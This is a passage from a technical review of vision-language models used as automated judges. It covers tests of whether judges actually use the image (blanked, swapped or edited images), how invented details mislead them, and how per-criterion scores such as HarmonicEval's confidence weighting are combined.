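Specific content that supported the wrong answer misled the judges. An invented name on a bench also misleads them, as does a false count in otherwise sound reasoning. In each case, the text sounds as if it came from looking at the picture. At least in these experiments, then, this apparent visual evidence explains the judges' errors better than a preference for fluency over truth. The experiments don't rule out an effect of fluency, because none compares a polished and a clumsy version of the same explanation.

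#### Do newer judges still have the problem?

Cai and colleagues found the effect in most of the newer judges, but it was usually smaller than in the open models. Plain justifications lowered the rejection rate for wrong answers from 35.4 to 27.1 percent with GPT-5.4 and from 40.6 to 33.0 percent with Gemini 3 Flash.

Two judges, by contrast, rejected more wrong answers when a plain justification was attached. The share rose from 61.5 to 67.7 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 28.1 to 38.5 percent for GPT-5.6 Luna, but with 96 wrong answers, these increases amount to only six and ten answers. Explanations did mislead Luna on a separate set of questions about objects in photographs, so it isn't generally immune to them. The result for Gemini 3.1 Pro is more encouraging because its verdicts hardly depended on what the explanation contained.

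The researchers ran the commercial judges at their lowest reasoning settings. More reasoning might help, though explanations still raised the ratings of wrong answers when the judges had to reason before giving a verdict. The problem also appeared on a set of 70 easy questions. The judges answered 93 percent of these correctly themselves, but persuasive explanations lowered the rate at which they rejected wrong answers from about 84 to 77 percent.

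Changing the prompt helped some judges. An instruction to be conservative about accepting answers raised Gemma 3-12B's rejection of wrong answers by 22.7 points but lowered InternVL3.5-8B's by 1.0. Telling judges to work out their own answer first also helped on average, but less than the conservative instruction. A developer would have to test such a prompt on the specific judge and measure its effect on wrong and correct answers separately.

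Results for other recent judges are harder to compare because the tasks differ. *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* (2026) reports that leading judges score 10 to 25 points below people on MMRB2, a benchmark that includes image editing. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a test of visual reasoning, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.6 Flash graded the same five models. GPT-5.6 Terra's scores were on average 2.4 points below the mean of the other two judges, which differed by 0.3 points. No judge clearly favoured models from its own developer.

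These three judges had reference answers and detailed marking instructions, so they could check much of an answer by comparing it with text. Their close agreement doesn't show how well they would detect an invented detail using only the image. When a question has one known answer, it is sensible to give the judge that answer so that it doesn't have to rely on the image alone. This is much harder for open-ended descriptions, because no reference can list every true detail that a good description might mention.

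## Testing whether a judge uses the image

A judge that accepts an invented detail may have misread the image or hardly used it. Comparing its accuracy with and without the image doesn't show which, because removing the image can make some verdicts wrong and others right, leaving overall accuracy about the same. A more direct test keeps the question and answer fixed, changes only the image, and checks whether the score changes accordingly. If the same text gets the same score whatever the image shows, that score can't reflect factual grounding.

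Large changes to the image, such as blacking it out, are easy to make, but their results are hard to interpret. Editing one detail gives more specific evidence, but only if the judge can detect the edit.

### Removing or swapping the image

*MM-JudgeBias* (Lee, Park and Im, 2026) tested 26 models as judges, four of them both with and without extended reasoning. The benchmark has 1,804 samples with images from 29 existing collections. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote three questions for each image, and human reviewers chose the best one and rejected any that people could answer without looking at the image. Smaller models wrote the answers. The judges wrote feedback on each answer and then scored it from 1 to 10.

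There are nine perturbations, with about 200 samples each. Five should lower the score: blacking out the image, deleting the question, doing both, substituting an unrelated image, or substituting an unrelated question. The other four should leave it unchanged: adding a description of the image to the question, adding an irrelevant image to a text-only task, changing the image's appearance, or printing words from the question on the image.

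For the changes that should lower the score, Lee and colleagues calculate Bias-Deviation:

BD = average of max(y − ŷ, 0) / (y − 1), over samples with y > 1

Here y is the original score and ŷ is the score after the change. A fall from 9 to 7 gives 2/8, or 0.25. A fall to 1 gives the maximum of 1, and a rise counts as 0. The measure for harmless changes is Bias-Conformity, which subtracts from 1 the ratio of the size of the score change to the largest possible score change. The same fall from 9 to 7 then gives 0.75.

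A judge that ignored the image would still have a BD slightly above zero, because BD counts random falls in score but not random rises. The variance of scores between repeated runs averaged 0.8 across the judges. For an answer with an original score of 8, normally distributed variation of that size would alone produce a BD of about 0.07.

| Judge | Black image | Black image, no question | Unrelated image | Unrelated question |
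|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.912 | 0.988 | 0.955 | 0.982 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, extended reasoning | 0.680 | 0.917 | 0.959 | 0.987 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 0.336 | 0.913 | 0.622 | 1.000 |
| o3 | 0.276 | 0.596 | 0.337 | 0.986 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.192 | 0.200 | 0.296 | 1.000 |
| LLaVA-Critic-72B | 0.147 | 0.373 | 0.250 | 0.989 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.049 | 0.138 | 0.160 | 0.992 |

Every judge in the table nearly always penalises an answer to the wrong question, a mismatch it can detect from the text alone. The judges differ far more when the image is wrong. GPT-5.1 gives the lowest possible score when the question doesn't match the answer, but lowers its score by less than a third of the possible amount when the image doesn't match. GPT-4.1 mini's score changes no more with a black image than it would from random variation.

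The judges vary too much to support general claims about VLM judges. GPT-4.1 mini can fairly be said to ignore the image on this test, but Gemini 3 Pro clearly uses it. A study of only OpenAI's models would have reached a very different conclusion from a study of only Anthropic's larger models. General ability is also a poor guide to how much a judge uses the image, since the small open model Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct reacted more than GPT-5.1 or o3 to every change of image. Training a model as a judge did not solve the problem either, as LLaVA-Critic-72B reacted less to an unrelated image than its 7B version did (0.250 against 0.452).

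Extended reasoning usually helped. With the image blacked out and the question deleted, it raised Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's BD from 0.544 to 0.890. Developers therefore need to test the model and settings they plan to use. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the ranking is weak evidence about current ones.

A high BD also shows only that a judge reacts to a gross mismatch. In one sample, a photograph of elephants replaced a financial report. A judge that penalises this mismatch might still miss one wrong figure in the correct report.

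### Does a blank image measure neglect?

One question asks for the sum of the numbers along a spiral, with the total reset after every 5. GPT-5.1 gave the answer 6 full marks both with the original image and with a black one. With the black image, it still wrote in its feedback that it had confirmed the order of the numbers from the picture.

This apparent neglect may instead be the judge's response to an image that seems to be missing by accident. According to the prompt, an image is included, and the judge must give a number for how well the answer follows the instruction. A person given the same prompt might suppose that the file had failed to load and mark only the reasoning. If the judge does the same, its score shows how it handles missing evidence rather than how much it relies on evidence it has.

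Experiments on models that answer questions, rather than judge answers, suggest that such assumptions matter. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models 200 questions about images they had not supplied. Every model confidently described visual details in over 60 percent of its answers on average. When the researchers told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, its accuracy on three benchmarks fell, so it evidently answers differently when told this.

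In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) gave models the right images for some questions and black or unrelated images for others. With an ordinary prompt, GPT-5.4 answered about 97 percent of the questions that had a black or unrelated image without expressing uncertainty. When the prompt told it to classify the image before answering, it wrongly treated only 24 percent of these images as related to the question. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 76 and 15 percent. The two measures differ somewhat, but these models could recognise most of the bad images and usually didn't mention them unprompted. Weaker models such as Gemma 3 4B often failed to recognise them even when told to classify the image.

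Lee and colleagues tested one version of this explanation by allowing three judges to answer "N/A" if they couldn't evaluate an answer. GPT-5 mini abstained on 87 percent of samples when the image was blacked out and the question deleted, but on only 9 percent when only the image was blacked out and 4 percent with an unrelated image.

Lee and colleagues excluded abstentions from their averages and found that the overall results changed little. But this removes the samples that the judge handled well. Counting each abstention as a full drop in score raises GPT-5 mini's BD from 0.34 to about 0.89 when both the image and the question are removed, but only from 0.11 to about 0.20 for a black image and from 0.18 to about 0.25 for an unrelated image. The lack of an option to abstain therefore explains most of this judge's poor result without either input, but little of its poor results with a black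 or unrelated image.

Prompts can also change the result. One prompt had the judge break the instruction into separate requirements, decide which depended on the image, and check each one. It raised GPT-5 mini's BD from 0.11 to 0.37 for black images and from 0.18 to 0.40 for unrelated ones, but lowered it from 0.995 to 0.852 for unrelated questions. *MJ1* (Kumar, Feng and Tang, 2026) trained a judge to follow a similar procedure, recording what it observes and verifying each claim before scoring. The trained judge reached 77.0 percent accuracy on MMRB2.

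An unrelated image is harder to mistake for a failed upload, but a judge can still disregard it. When the image of elephants replaced the financial report, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B-Instruct described the elephants correctly in its feedback. It then reasoned that the image was unrelated to the task, so it didn't matter that the answer left it out, and praised the calculations without checking the figures against the image.

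For an automated pipeline, both explanations describe a serious failure, because nobody learns that the evidence is missing. But a blank image is an unreliable test of how a judge treats ordinary images, and the error can go either way. A judge may also lower its score because the picture is black. In *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, Khanbayov and Kurban found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its verdict on 90 percent of samples when the image was replaced with a blank one, but on only 33 percent when it was replaced with an image from another sample. In MM-JudgeBias, the same model, with extended reasoning, reacted more strongly to an unrelated image (0.905) than to a black one (0.556). The two studies use different texts and scoring rules, so they are only loosely comparable, but they give little reason to treat a reaction to blank images as a stable property of a judge.

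### Making a false claim true

In their main test, Khanbayov and Kurban take a correct step-by-step answer and change one visual claim to make it false, for example by stating that the tallest bar in a chart is blue when it isn't. They then edit the chart so that the tallest bar is blue, rather than replacing it with a blank or unrelated image. The judge scores the same text with both versions of the chart. A judge that relies on the image should reject the claim before the edit and accept it afterwards.

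Some verdicts may change for no good reason, so the researchers also re-encode the original image, which alters the file but not what the picture shows. The Verdict Grounding Score (VGS) is the difference between two rates:

VGS = share of verdicts that change after the edit − share that change after re-encoding

If 60 percent of verdicts change after the edit and 4 percent after re-encoding, VGS is 0.56. A judge that never uses the image scores 0, and one that always follows the edit scores 1. A judge that was wrong both before and after every edit would also score 1, so VGS measures use of the image and not accuracy.

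The second measure, the error-detection rate, uses only the original image. The judge scores the correct answer and the version with the false visual claim, and the rate is the share of samples in which it scores the correct answer higher. If the wording doesn't reveal which answer is correct, a judge without the image can exceed 0.5 only by luck, and ties would lower its rate.

The table shows averages over four datasets for six of the nine judges.

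| Judge | Error-detection rate | VGS |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| VisualPRM-8B | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 0.48 | −0.01 |

These averages weight each dataset equally, although two have 100 samples or slightly more and the others have only 16 and 22. On the two larger datasets, Gemini 3.5 Flash averages 0.83 for detection and 0.58 for VGS. It is the newest judge in the study and has the highest average on both measures.

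#### Why a low score can be a false alarm

Editing an image can change a judge's verdict only if the judge detects the change. If the new colour is too faint to detect, the judge will keep rejecting the claim, just as it would if it ignored the image. It will also keep rejecting the claim if it detects the new colour but a strong expectation outweighs it. VGS can't distinguish either case from neglect of the image.

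Edits that people can't see are a practical problem. Khanbayov and Kurban also tried recolouring objects in photographs from another dataset, GQA, but human reviewers accepted only 70 of 100 edits. In 16 of the 30 failures, the reviewers couldn't see the new colour. The researchers dropped GQA because they had required 95 percent acceptance in advance.

Let π₁ be the share of original images in which the judge reads the relevant detail correctly, π₂ the corresponding share for edited images, and n the share of verdicts that change after re-encoding. Under the study's assumptions,

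error-detection rate = π₁

VGS = π₂ − n

error-detection rate − VGS = (π₁ − π₂) + n

For LLaVA-OneVision on charts, detection is 0.65, VGS is 0.21 and n is 0.03. Of the 0.44 gap between detection and VGS, 0.41 therefore reflects details that the judge could read in the original image but not in the edited one. Across the 18 combinations of judge and dataset with larger samples, judges responded to a median of only 54 percent of the edits whose original detail they could read.

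VGS therefore underestimates how well a judge reads real images, unless editing makes the detail easier to read. An auditor who relied on VGS alone could reject a judge that does use the image.

The clearest example is Llama 3.2 Vision on ScienceQA. Each of the 22 questions shows a map of the United States with one state highlighted and asks for that state's capital. The judge scored the correct answer above the false one every time, a detection rate of 1.00. But when the researchers moved the highlight to match the false answer, none of the judge's verdicts changed, and its VGS was 0.00. Chance can't explain the detection rate. Without the map, judges identified the correct answer at most 64 percent of the time, and at that rate the probability of getting all 22 right is below 1 in 10,000.

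However, a low VGS may come from the scoring rule rather than from the judge's failure to perceive the edit. VGS counts only scores that cross the threshold between rejection and acceptance. The judge's raw scores moved by 1.7 points on average after the edit but rarely crossed that threshold, so VGS didn't count most of the movement.

#### How far the evidence goes

The equations depend on three main assumptions:

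- The image affects the verdict only through whether the judge's reading of one detail matches the claim.
- The true and false answers are equally plausible as text.
- A judge that misreads the original image never happens to read the false value that the researchers inserted.

The last assumption fails for details with only two possible values, because any misreading then gives the other value. This affects MathVista and HallusionBench, which is one of the two larger datasets. The first assumption also fails on MathVista, where three of the four judges checked scored correct answers at about 7 to 9 out of 10 when they ended in "yes" but about 3 to 5 when they ended in "no". When Khanbayov and Kurban asked judges to name the detail directly, the share of correct readings should have matched the detection rate, but the two differed by 0.86 for Llama 3.2 Vision on ScienceQA. The equations are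 therefore more useful for explaining what can go wrong than for counting missed edits precisely.

There is stronger evidence for the general pattern that VGS is no higher than the detection rate, which held in 35 of 36 combinations of judge and dataset. The researchers had seen this pattern before they derived the theory, so they also made a written prediction for a new judge, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, and it held on all four datasets.

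They identify six of the 36 combinations as false alarms, with VGS below 0.20 and detection above 0.5. Sampling error makes some of these doubtful. Llama's detection rate of 0.51 on 100 charts and InternVL3's 0.56 on 16 figures are both well within the range of guessing. Llama on ScienceQA and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on HallusionBench (0.71 on 104 samples) are clearly above 0.5. The other four may still be genuine, because a blind judge that often gave ties would score well below 0.5.

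Another experiment did not support the idea that small edits are the problem. The researchers changed the values of chart bars by different amounts, expecting verdicts to follow large changes more often. Three of the four judges did not show this pattern, and the fourth showed almost no difference. It is also unclear how well either measure reflects a judge's ordinary work. When eight judges had to choose the best of several answers, neither VGS nor the detection rate reliably predicted how often they chose a false one.

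### What a sound test needs

An image-side test needs an irrelevant edit as a control, because some verdicts change after any change to the image file. In Khanbayov and Kurban's study, 41 percent of verdicts changed after the relevant edit and 3.8 percent after re-encoding. Re-encoding doesn't reproduce the traces an editing tool leaves, so for eight judges they applied the same tool to an irrelevant part of the image. Using this control instead changed VGS by 0.025 on average and 0.125 at most.

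The control edit must be irrelevant to the answer. The alterations that MM-JudgeBias treats as harmless include mirroring the image and rotating it by 180 degrees, which can make a correct statement about left and right false. After alterations from this set, GPT-5.1's scores moved by an average of 13 percent of the largest possible change. Its scores fell by 19 percent for a black image, which is not much more, so without a control that fall would look like a stronger reaction to missing evidence than it probably is.

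The test also needs to measure how often the judge detects errors when given the original image. If it detects clearly more errors with the image than without it, a low VGS does not show that it ignores the image. If the detection rate and VGS are both low, the cause is unclear. On charts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a detection rate of 0.21 and a VGS of 0.04, yet it changed 95 percent of its verdicts when the chart was blank. It may have been unable to read the bars precisely, or it may have given both answers the same score. Asking the judge directly about the detail, as Park and colleagues did, helps distinguish poor perception from a failure to use what it perceived.

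Finally, the true and false versions have to be equally fluent and plausible, or the judge can find the error without the image. Park and colleagues' judges were much better at rejecting false visual details when the reasoning was faulty too.

Subtler clues can also spoil a test. Khanbayov and Kurban's first ScienceQA answers named the highlighted state, so a judge could spot the wrong capital from geography alone. They removed the name from the answers and the question, but judges without the map still detected nearly every error, because the false capital was almost never among the multiple-choice options. When they used only false capitals that were among the options, detection without the map fell to between 0.36 and 0.64, but only 22 of the 48 questions remained. They noticed the problem only because they ran the detection check without the image, which is easy to add to any similar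 test.

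## Scoring each criterion separately and combining the scores

A judge that uses the image still has to balance what the image shows against the quality of the writing, and a single overall score doesn't reveal that balance. BIRCH gives the judge a corrected text for comparison to try to improve the verdict. Another approach is to ask about one criterion at a time and combine the scores with an explicit formula. This makes the weights visible, but someone still has to choose them. The method also depends on the judge actually scoring correctness when asked to.

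### How HarmonicEval works

The researchers who built MMHE also designed HarmonicEval, which uses GPT-4o and needs no reference texts. It scores a text in three steps.

1. GPT-4o receives five separate prompts, one each for correctness, completeness, clarity, fluency and conciseness. Each prompt defines the criterion and describes what the ratings from 1 to 5 mean.
2. For each criterion c, the metric takes the probability P_c(r) that the model assigns to each rating r, and calculates the expected score and its standard deviation:

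   s_c = Σ r P_c(r)

   σ_c = √( Σ (r − s_c)² P_c(r) )

3. It adds up the five expected scores, giving more weight to those with a small standard deviation:

   S = Σ w_c s_c, where w_c ∝ σ_c^(−2(1−γ)/γ) and the weights sum to 1

Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.1 to a correctness rating of 3, 0.7 to a rating of 4 and 0.2 to a rating of 5. The expected score is 4.1 and σ is 0.54. If the probabilities were spread more widely, σ would be larger and correctness would count for less.

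The constant γ controls how strongly the weights depend on the standard deviations (σ). At γ = 1, all criteria have equal weight. At γ = 0.5, the weights are proportional to 1/σ², and as γ approaches 0, the criterion with the smallest σ gets all the weight. HarmonicEval uses γ = 0.75, which makes the weights proportional to σ^(−2/3). Halving a criterion's σ then multiplies its weight by about 1.6 before rescaling.

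### Small gains at five times the cost

The table shows how often four methods, all using GPT-4o, agreed with the annotators' choice of the best text in MMHE. GPT-FLEUR and the method in the second row each use one prompt and return one overall score.

| Method | Referring expressions (%) | Question answering (%) | Documents (%) | Captions (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-FLEUR | 60.1 | 75.0 | 76.5 | 76.0 | 71.9 |
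| One prompt listing all five criteria | 62.0 | 73.5 | 75.9 | 76.5 | 72.0 |
| Five prompts, plain average | 65.7 | 75.0 | 73.4 | 76.5 | 72.6 |
| HarmonicEval | 66.6 | 76.4 | 73.4 | 77.0 | 73.4 |

Each task has 100 images, so the average gain of 0.8 points over a plain average amounts to about three images in 400, and the gain of 1.4 points over a single prompt amounts to about six. On captions, the weights improved accuracy by 0.5 points, which is less than one image and may come from a tie counted as half. If two methods disagreed on 20 of the 400 images, chance would typically produce a difference of four or five images. The results are compatible with a small benefit from the weights or with none.

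Separate prompts seem to help most with referring expressions, although the single prompt did better on documents. The benefit also depends on the model. With LLaVA-1.5-13B, HarmonicEval averaged 69.7 percent and FLEUR 68.5. With the smaller LLaVA-1.5-7B, FLEUR did better, at 68.6 percent against 67.4, because the model rated conciseness lower than people did, and one badly judged criterion can make the combined score less accurate.

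HarmonicEval's separate scores are mainly useful for the criteria that concern the writing. For captions, its fluency score had a Kendall correlation of 0.364 with human fluency ratings, compared with 0.291 for GPT-FLEUR's overall score. For conciseness, the figures were 0.228 and 0.134. Asking GPT-4o specifically about correctness did little to improve its detection of errors. HarmonicEval's correctness score had a correlation of 0.447 for captions, slightly less than the 0.475 of GPT-FLEUR's overall score, and the two were also nearly equal on question answering (0.535 and 0.547) and documents (0.600 and 0.590).

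The separate scores may help developers understand what is wrong with a text. Five annotators compared explanations from HarmonicEval and FLEUR for 100 texts and found HarmonicEval's more informative in 71 cases and FLEUR's in 18. FLEUR's usual model, LLaVA-1.5-13B, is much weaker than GPT-4o, which may account for part of the difference.

HarmonicEval takes five times as much computation as a method with one prompt. The model could give all five scores in one reply, but HarmonicEval requests them separately because a combined reply makes the expected scores and standard deviations harder to calculate.

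### Confidence is not importance

Inverse-variance weighting (1/σ²) is the best way to combine several unbiased measurements of the same quantity. If two thermometers measure the same room, the more precise reading should count for more. Correctness and fluency are different quantities, so a precise fluency score doesn't make up for an uncertain correctness score. HarmonicEval acknowledges that the assumption behind this weighting fails when each criterion has its own variance, and uses γ = 0.75 as a compromise.

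They also expect the weights to adapt to the task. If a criterion doesn't apply to a text, the model's rating should be less certain, and the criterion will then count for less. That may happen, but a rating can also be uncertain because the criterion is hard to judge, and checking facts against an image is usually harder than checking grammar.

Suppose a caption scores 2 for correctness with σ = 0.8, and just under 5 for fluency with σ = 0.2. Leaving out the other criteria, the unscaled weights are 0.8^(−2/3) = 1.16 for correctness and 0.2^(−2/3) = 2.92 for fluency. These rescale to 0.28 and 0.72, so the total is about 4.15, compared with 3.5 for a plain average. A caption that scores 4 on both criteria would total 4 whatever the weights, so this weighting ranks it below the fluent but mostly false caption.

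In a plain average of all five criteria, the three that concern the writing have 60 percent of the weight. If σ were 0.2 for each of those three and 0.8 for both correctness and completeness, the combined share of the three writing criteria would rise to 79 percent.

The scale makes this more likely. An expected score can be close to 5 only if nearly all the probability is on the rating 5, so σ must be small. At an expected score of 4.9, σ cannot exceed 0.62, while at 3 it can be as high as 2. Since most texts in MMHE are fluent, their fluency scores will often be near the top of the scale and receive a large weight for that reason alone.

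The same weighting can also help penalise false captions. If the judge gives a caption a 1 for correctness with little uncertainty, that score has a small σ and a large weight. The scheme is therefore most lenient towards falsehoods that the judge scores with high uncertainty. These are probably common among plausible errors, and discouraging them would require a penalty that doesn't shrink as uncertainty grows.

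### Can judges keep the criteria apart?

Any formula for combining scores relies on each score measuring what its name suggests. If a spelling mistake also lowers the correctness score, the total penalises it twice, and the stated weights no longer describe how much each criterion affects the total.

#### Evidence from text evaluation

*Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (Hu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tested this with controlled edits to 1,000 texts, including summaries, paraphrases and descriptions of tables. GPT-4 made 18 types of edit, each aimed at one criterion, and human annotators checked a sample to see which criteria the edits affected. The LLM judges scored the original and edited versions on each criterion. The table shows how many points GPT-3.5's scores fell after three of these types of edit.

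| Edit | Grammar | No contradictions | No unsupported claims | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | 3.65 | 1.22 | 0.48 | 1.70 |
| Unsupported details added | 0.41 | 1.18 | 2.17 | 0.39 |
| Facts contradicted | 2.78 | 3.68 | 3.41 | 3.09 |

Edits that contradicted the source lowered the grammar score by 2.78 points, although the edited sentences were still grammatical. Spelling mistakes also lowered the score for avoiding contradictions. Each score therefore reflected a general impression of the text as well as the criterion in the prompt.

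The results for unsupported details are the best argument for scoring each criterion separately. Adding such details lowered the overall score by only 0.39 points, less than a quarter of the fall for spelling mistakes. When the prompt asked specifically about unsupported claims, the score fell by 2.17 points. GPT-3.5 could evidently detect many of the additions but gave them little weight in its overall score. The edits weren't equally severe, and the spelling edits put mistakes in several words, so the ratio doesn't measure the relative weight the model gives to truth and spelling. Contradictions also lowered the overall score the most, which doesn't fit a simple preference for good writing over truth.

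GPT-4 responded better than GPT-3.5 to the edits that should have changed a score, but it was worse at keeping unrelated scores unchanged. Hu and colleagues tried telling the judges to consider only the stated criterion, having them list problems before scoring, and having them check their own evaluations. None of these methods helped consistently.

These models are old, but later text judges show similar patterns. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) had four judges score answers overall and on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. Rank correlations between most pairs of criteria were above 0.93. Conciseness correlated less with the other criteria, but it had almost no influence on the overall verdicts. High correlations alone don't prove that a judge confuses the criteria, because the answers' real qualities may correlate too.

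People also mix up criteria. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* found that human "correctness" labels for 90 text answers correlated at 0.94 with the labels for overall helpfulness, even though the instructions asked for a fact check. A judge that perfectly separated correctness from helpfulness would seem inaccurate when measured against these labels.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) compared LLM judges with trained people who had scored the same English essays. It measured the halo effect as the correlation between a rater's scores on different criteria after a statistical model had accounted for the quality of the essay. On one set of essays, the median correlation was 0.19 for the judges and 0.36 and 0.47 for the two human raters. On another, it was 0.37 for the judges and 0.53 and 0.59 for the human raters. The estimates varied considerably with the method of calculation,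 and Sunkavalli regards the comparison as unresolved, but it gives no reason to think that judges have a larger halo effect than people.

Separate prompts reduced the effect. When Sunkavalli asked about each criterion in its own call rather than all at once, the median correlation among six low-cost judges fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six improved. This result supports HarmonicEval's first step better than the method's small accuracy gains do, though it comes from essays without images.

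#### Multi-Crit

For judges that also see an image, *Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2025) provides human preferences on separate criteria for pairs of responses. Its open-ended part has 299 pairs, including detailed captions and answers to people's questions about their own images. The five criteria for this part are completeness, visual grounding, absence of hallucination, expressiveness and clarity. "Visual grounding" here means referring to visible details, so it is closer to informativeness than to factual grounding.

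Nine doctoral students compared pairs of responses, and three of them judged each pair on one criterion at a time. Xiong and colleagues kept a label only if all three agreed, or if two agreed and the third called it a tie. In 68.9 percent of the pairs, people preferred one response on at least one criterion and the other response on another.

That share would be lower in ordinary use. Multi-Crit excludes most pairs of responses that differed greatly in length, and every pair on which GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all chose the same response overall. Its final selection also favours pairs with conflicting preferences. Multi-Crit therefore tests hard cases, and its results don't show how often a judge fails on typical answers.

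Xiong and colleagues use three measures. X is the set of all pairs of responses, and X* is the subset in which at least two criteria favour different responses. For pair x and criterion c, y_c is the response people preferred and ŷ_c is the response the judge chose. The function 1[ ] is 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise.

Pluralistic accuracy is the share of pairs in which the judge is right on every criterion:

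PAcc = (1/|X|) Σ_{x in X} 1[ŷ_c = y_c for every c]

Trade-off sensitivity is the share of conflicting pairs in which the judge also makes different choices on two criteria where people did:

TOS = (1/|X*|) Σ_{x in X*} 1[ŷ_c ≠ ŷ_d for some c, d with y_c ≠ y_d]

The conflict matching rate counts each pair of conflicting criteria separately and requires both choices to be right:

CMR = (conflicts in which ŷ_c = y_c and ŷ_d = y_d) / (all conflicts between two criteria)

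Suppose people prefer response A for completeness but B for clarity and absence of hallucination. If a judge chooses A for completeness and absence of hallucination but B for clarity, the pair counts towards TOS because the judge identifies a trade-off. The judge gets one of the two conflicts right, completeness versus clarity, but gets no credit under PAcc because it is wrong on hallucination.

The table shows results for six of the 25 judges. Each judge received a separate prompt for every criterion.

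| Judge | PAcc (%) | TOS (%) | CMR (%) | Hallucination (%) | Expressiveness (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 32.78 | 64.56 | 43.11 | 65.75 | 69.43 |
| GPT-4o | 31.44 | 66.02 | 44.91 | 65.75 | 76.17 |
| GPT-5 | 29.77 | 62.62 | 38.52 | 75.69 | 58.55 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28.76 | 66.50 | 37.92 | 70.17 | 62.18 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 18.39 | 34.47 | 18.36 | 59.12 | 55.44 |
| LLaVA-Critic-7B | 11.70 | 43.20 | 14.17 | 29.82 | 50.28 |

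The highest PAcc was only 32.78 percent, partly because each pair has 3.3 criteria on average and a single mistake fails the whole pair. A judge with o4-mini's average accuracy of 69.67 percent and unrelated mistakes across criteria would reach a PAcc of about 30 percent. A judge that made no distinction between criteria, and so named the same winner on all of them, could be right on at most the 31.1 percent of pairs without a conflict. The best result in the study was barely above that limit.

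The conflicts give clearer evidence of confusion. If o4-mini's mistakes were unrelated to one another, it would match about 49 percent of conflicts, but it matched only 43 percent. It chose the same response on every criterion in about 35 percent of the pairs with a conflict. Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct did so in nearly two thirds of these pairs, and its CMR of 18 percent is below the 25 percent expected from guessing separately on each criterion.

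In one pair, the question asks for a man's age within a single decade and a description of his hair. The first response says that he is in his 30s but also mentions period clothing and an early twentieth-century style that the image doesn't support. The second gives an age range that spans two decades but adds no such details. People preferred the first response for completeness and the second for absence of hallucination. With a separate prompt for each criterion, o4-mini chose correctly on both. When one prompt contained both criteria, it treated the second response's wide age range as a factual problem and chose the first response for both criteria.

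Combining the criteria in one prompt lowered GPT-4o's CMR from 44.91 to 26.35 percent but improved GPT-5's from 38.52 to 43.51 percent. A developer can't know whether separate prompts are worth the extra cost without testing the particular model.

GPT-4o was 10 points more accurate at judging expressiveness than hallucination, while GPT-5 was 17 points more accurate at judging hallucination. With about 200 comparisons per criterion, a gap of up to nine points could easily be chance, so GPT-5's gap is much firmer evidence than GPT-4o's. The seven commercial judges in the study averaged 69 percent accuracy on hallucination, 66 percent on expressiveness and 63 percent on clarity, so they were not generally worse at judging truth than style when the prompt asked about hallucination directly. All of them date from 2025 or earlier, and newer judges may do better on every criterion.

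Training a judge on overall preferences can make it worse at choosing the response with fewer hallucinations. LLaVA-Critic-7B, which was trained this way, chose that response only 29.82 percent of the time, too far below the 50 percent expected from guessing to be due to chance. The model it was trained from reached 43.10 percent. A likely cause is that the judge prefers richer responses, since people often preferred one response for completeness or expressiveness and the other for absence of hallucination. Adding this judge's hallucination score to a total would favour the wrong response more often than the right one, and giving the score more weight would make the total worse.

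Training judges on individual criteria might help. *FRABench and UFEval* presents a judge trained this way for text and images, and argues that because criteria are interconnected, learning some of them improves judgments on others outside the training data. But a judge can rely too much on these connections, so a test of such a judge should include pairs in which the criteria conflict.

### Ways to combine the scores

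Even if every criterion score were accurate, the choice of rule could change which text comes first. Suppose a photograph shows a cyclist waiting beside a red bus, and three captions have these scores:

| Caption | Correctness | Completeness | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: "A cyclist in a yellow helmet waits beside a red bus as a crowd gets on." | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| B: "A cyclist are waiting beside red van." | 4 | 4 | 3 |
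| C: "Vehicle outdoors." | 5 | 1 | 4 |

The helmet and the crowd in caption A are invented, and caption B describes the bus as a van. The next table shows the results of applying six rules to these scores. The confidence weights use σ = 0.8 for correctness and completeness and σ = 0.2 for fluency.

| Rule | A | B | C | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 4.00 | 3.67 | 3.33 | A |
| Confidence weights, γ = 0.75 | 4.34 | 3.44 | 3.56 | A |
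| Fixed weights of 3, 2 and 1 | 3.50 | 3.83 | 3.50 | B |
| Weights of 1, 3 and 1, fitted to readers who like detail | 4.40 | 3.80 | 2.40 | A |
| Correctness of at least 3, then equal weights | rejected | 3.67 | 3.33 | B |
| Correctness of 5, then equal weights | rejected | rejected | 3.33 | C |

#### Fixed weights

Fixed weights, such as those in THumB's scoring rule, let a developer state in advance what matters. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a scheme for evaluating research reports that gives core requirements a weight of 3, supporting ones 2 and optional ones 1. Two judges gave the same verdict on 81 percent of core requirements, 81 percent of supporting ones and 74 percent of optional ones. In that test, at least, the heavier weights fell on requirements that the judges could assess fairly consistently.

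Stated weights can still be misleading, because a criterion that hardly varies between systems will hardly affect their ranking.

Any weighted sum also lets one quality compensate for another. With weights of 3 for correctness and 1 for fluency, three extra points for fluency offset one lost point for correctness. That is hard to justify when an incorrect description leads a blind pedestrian to think the road is clear.

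#### Weights fitted to human choices

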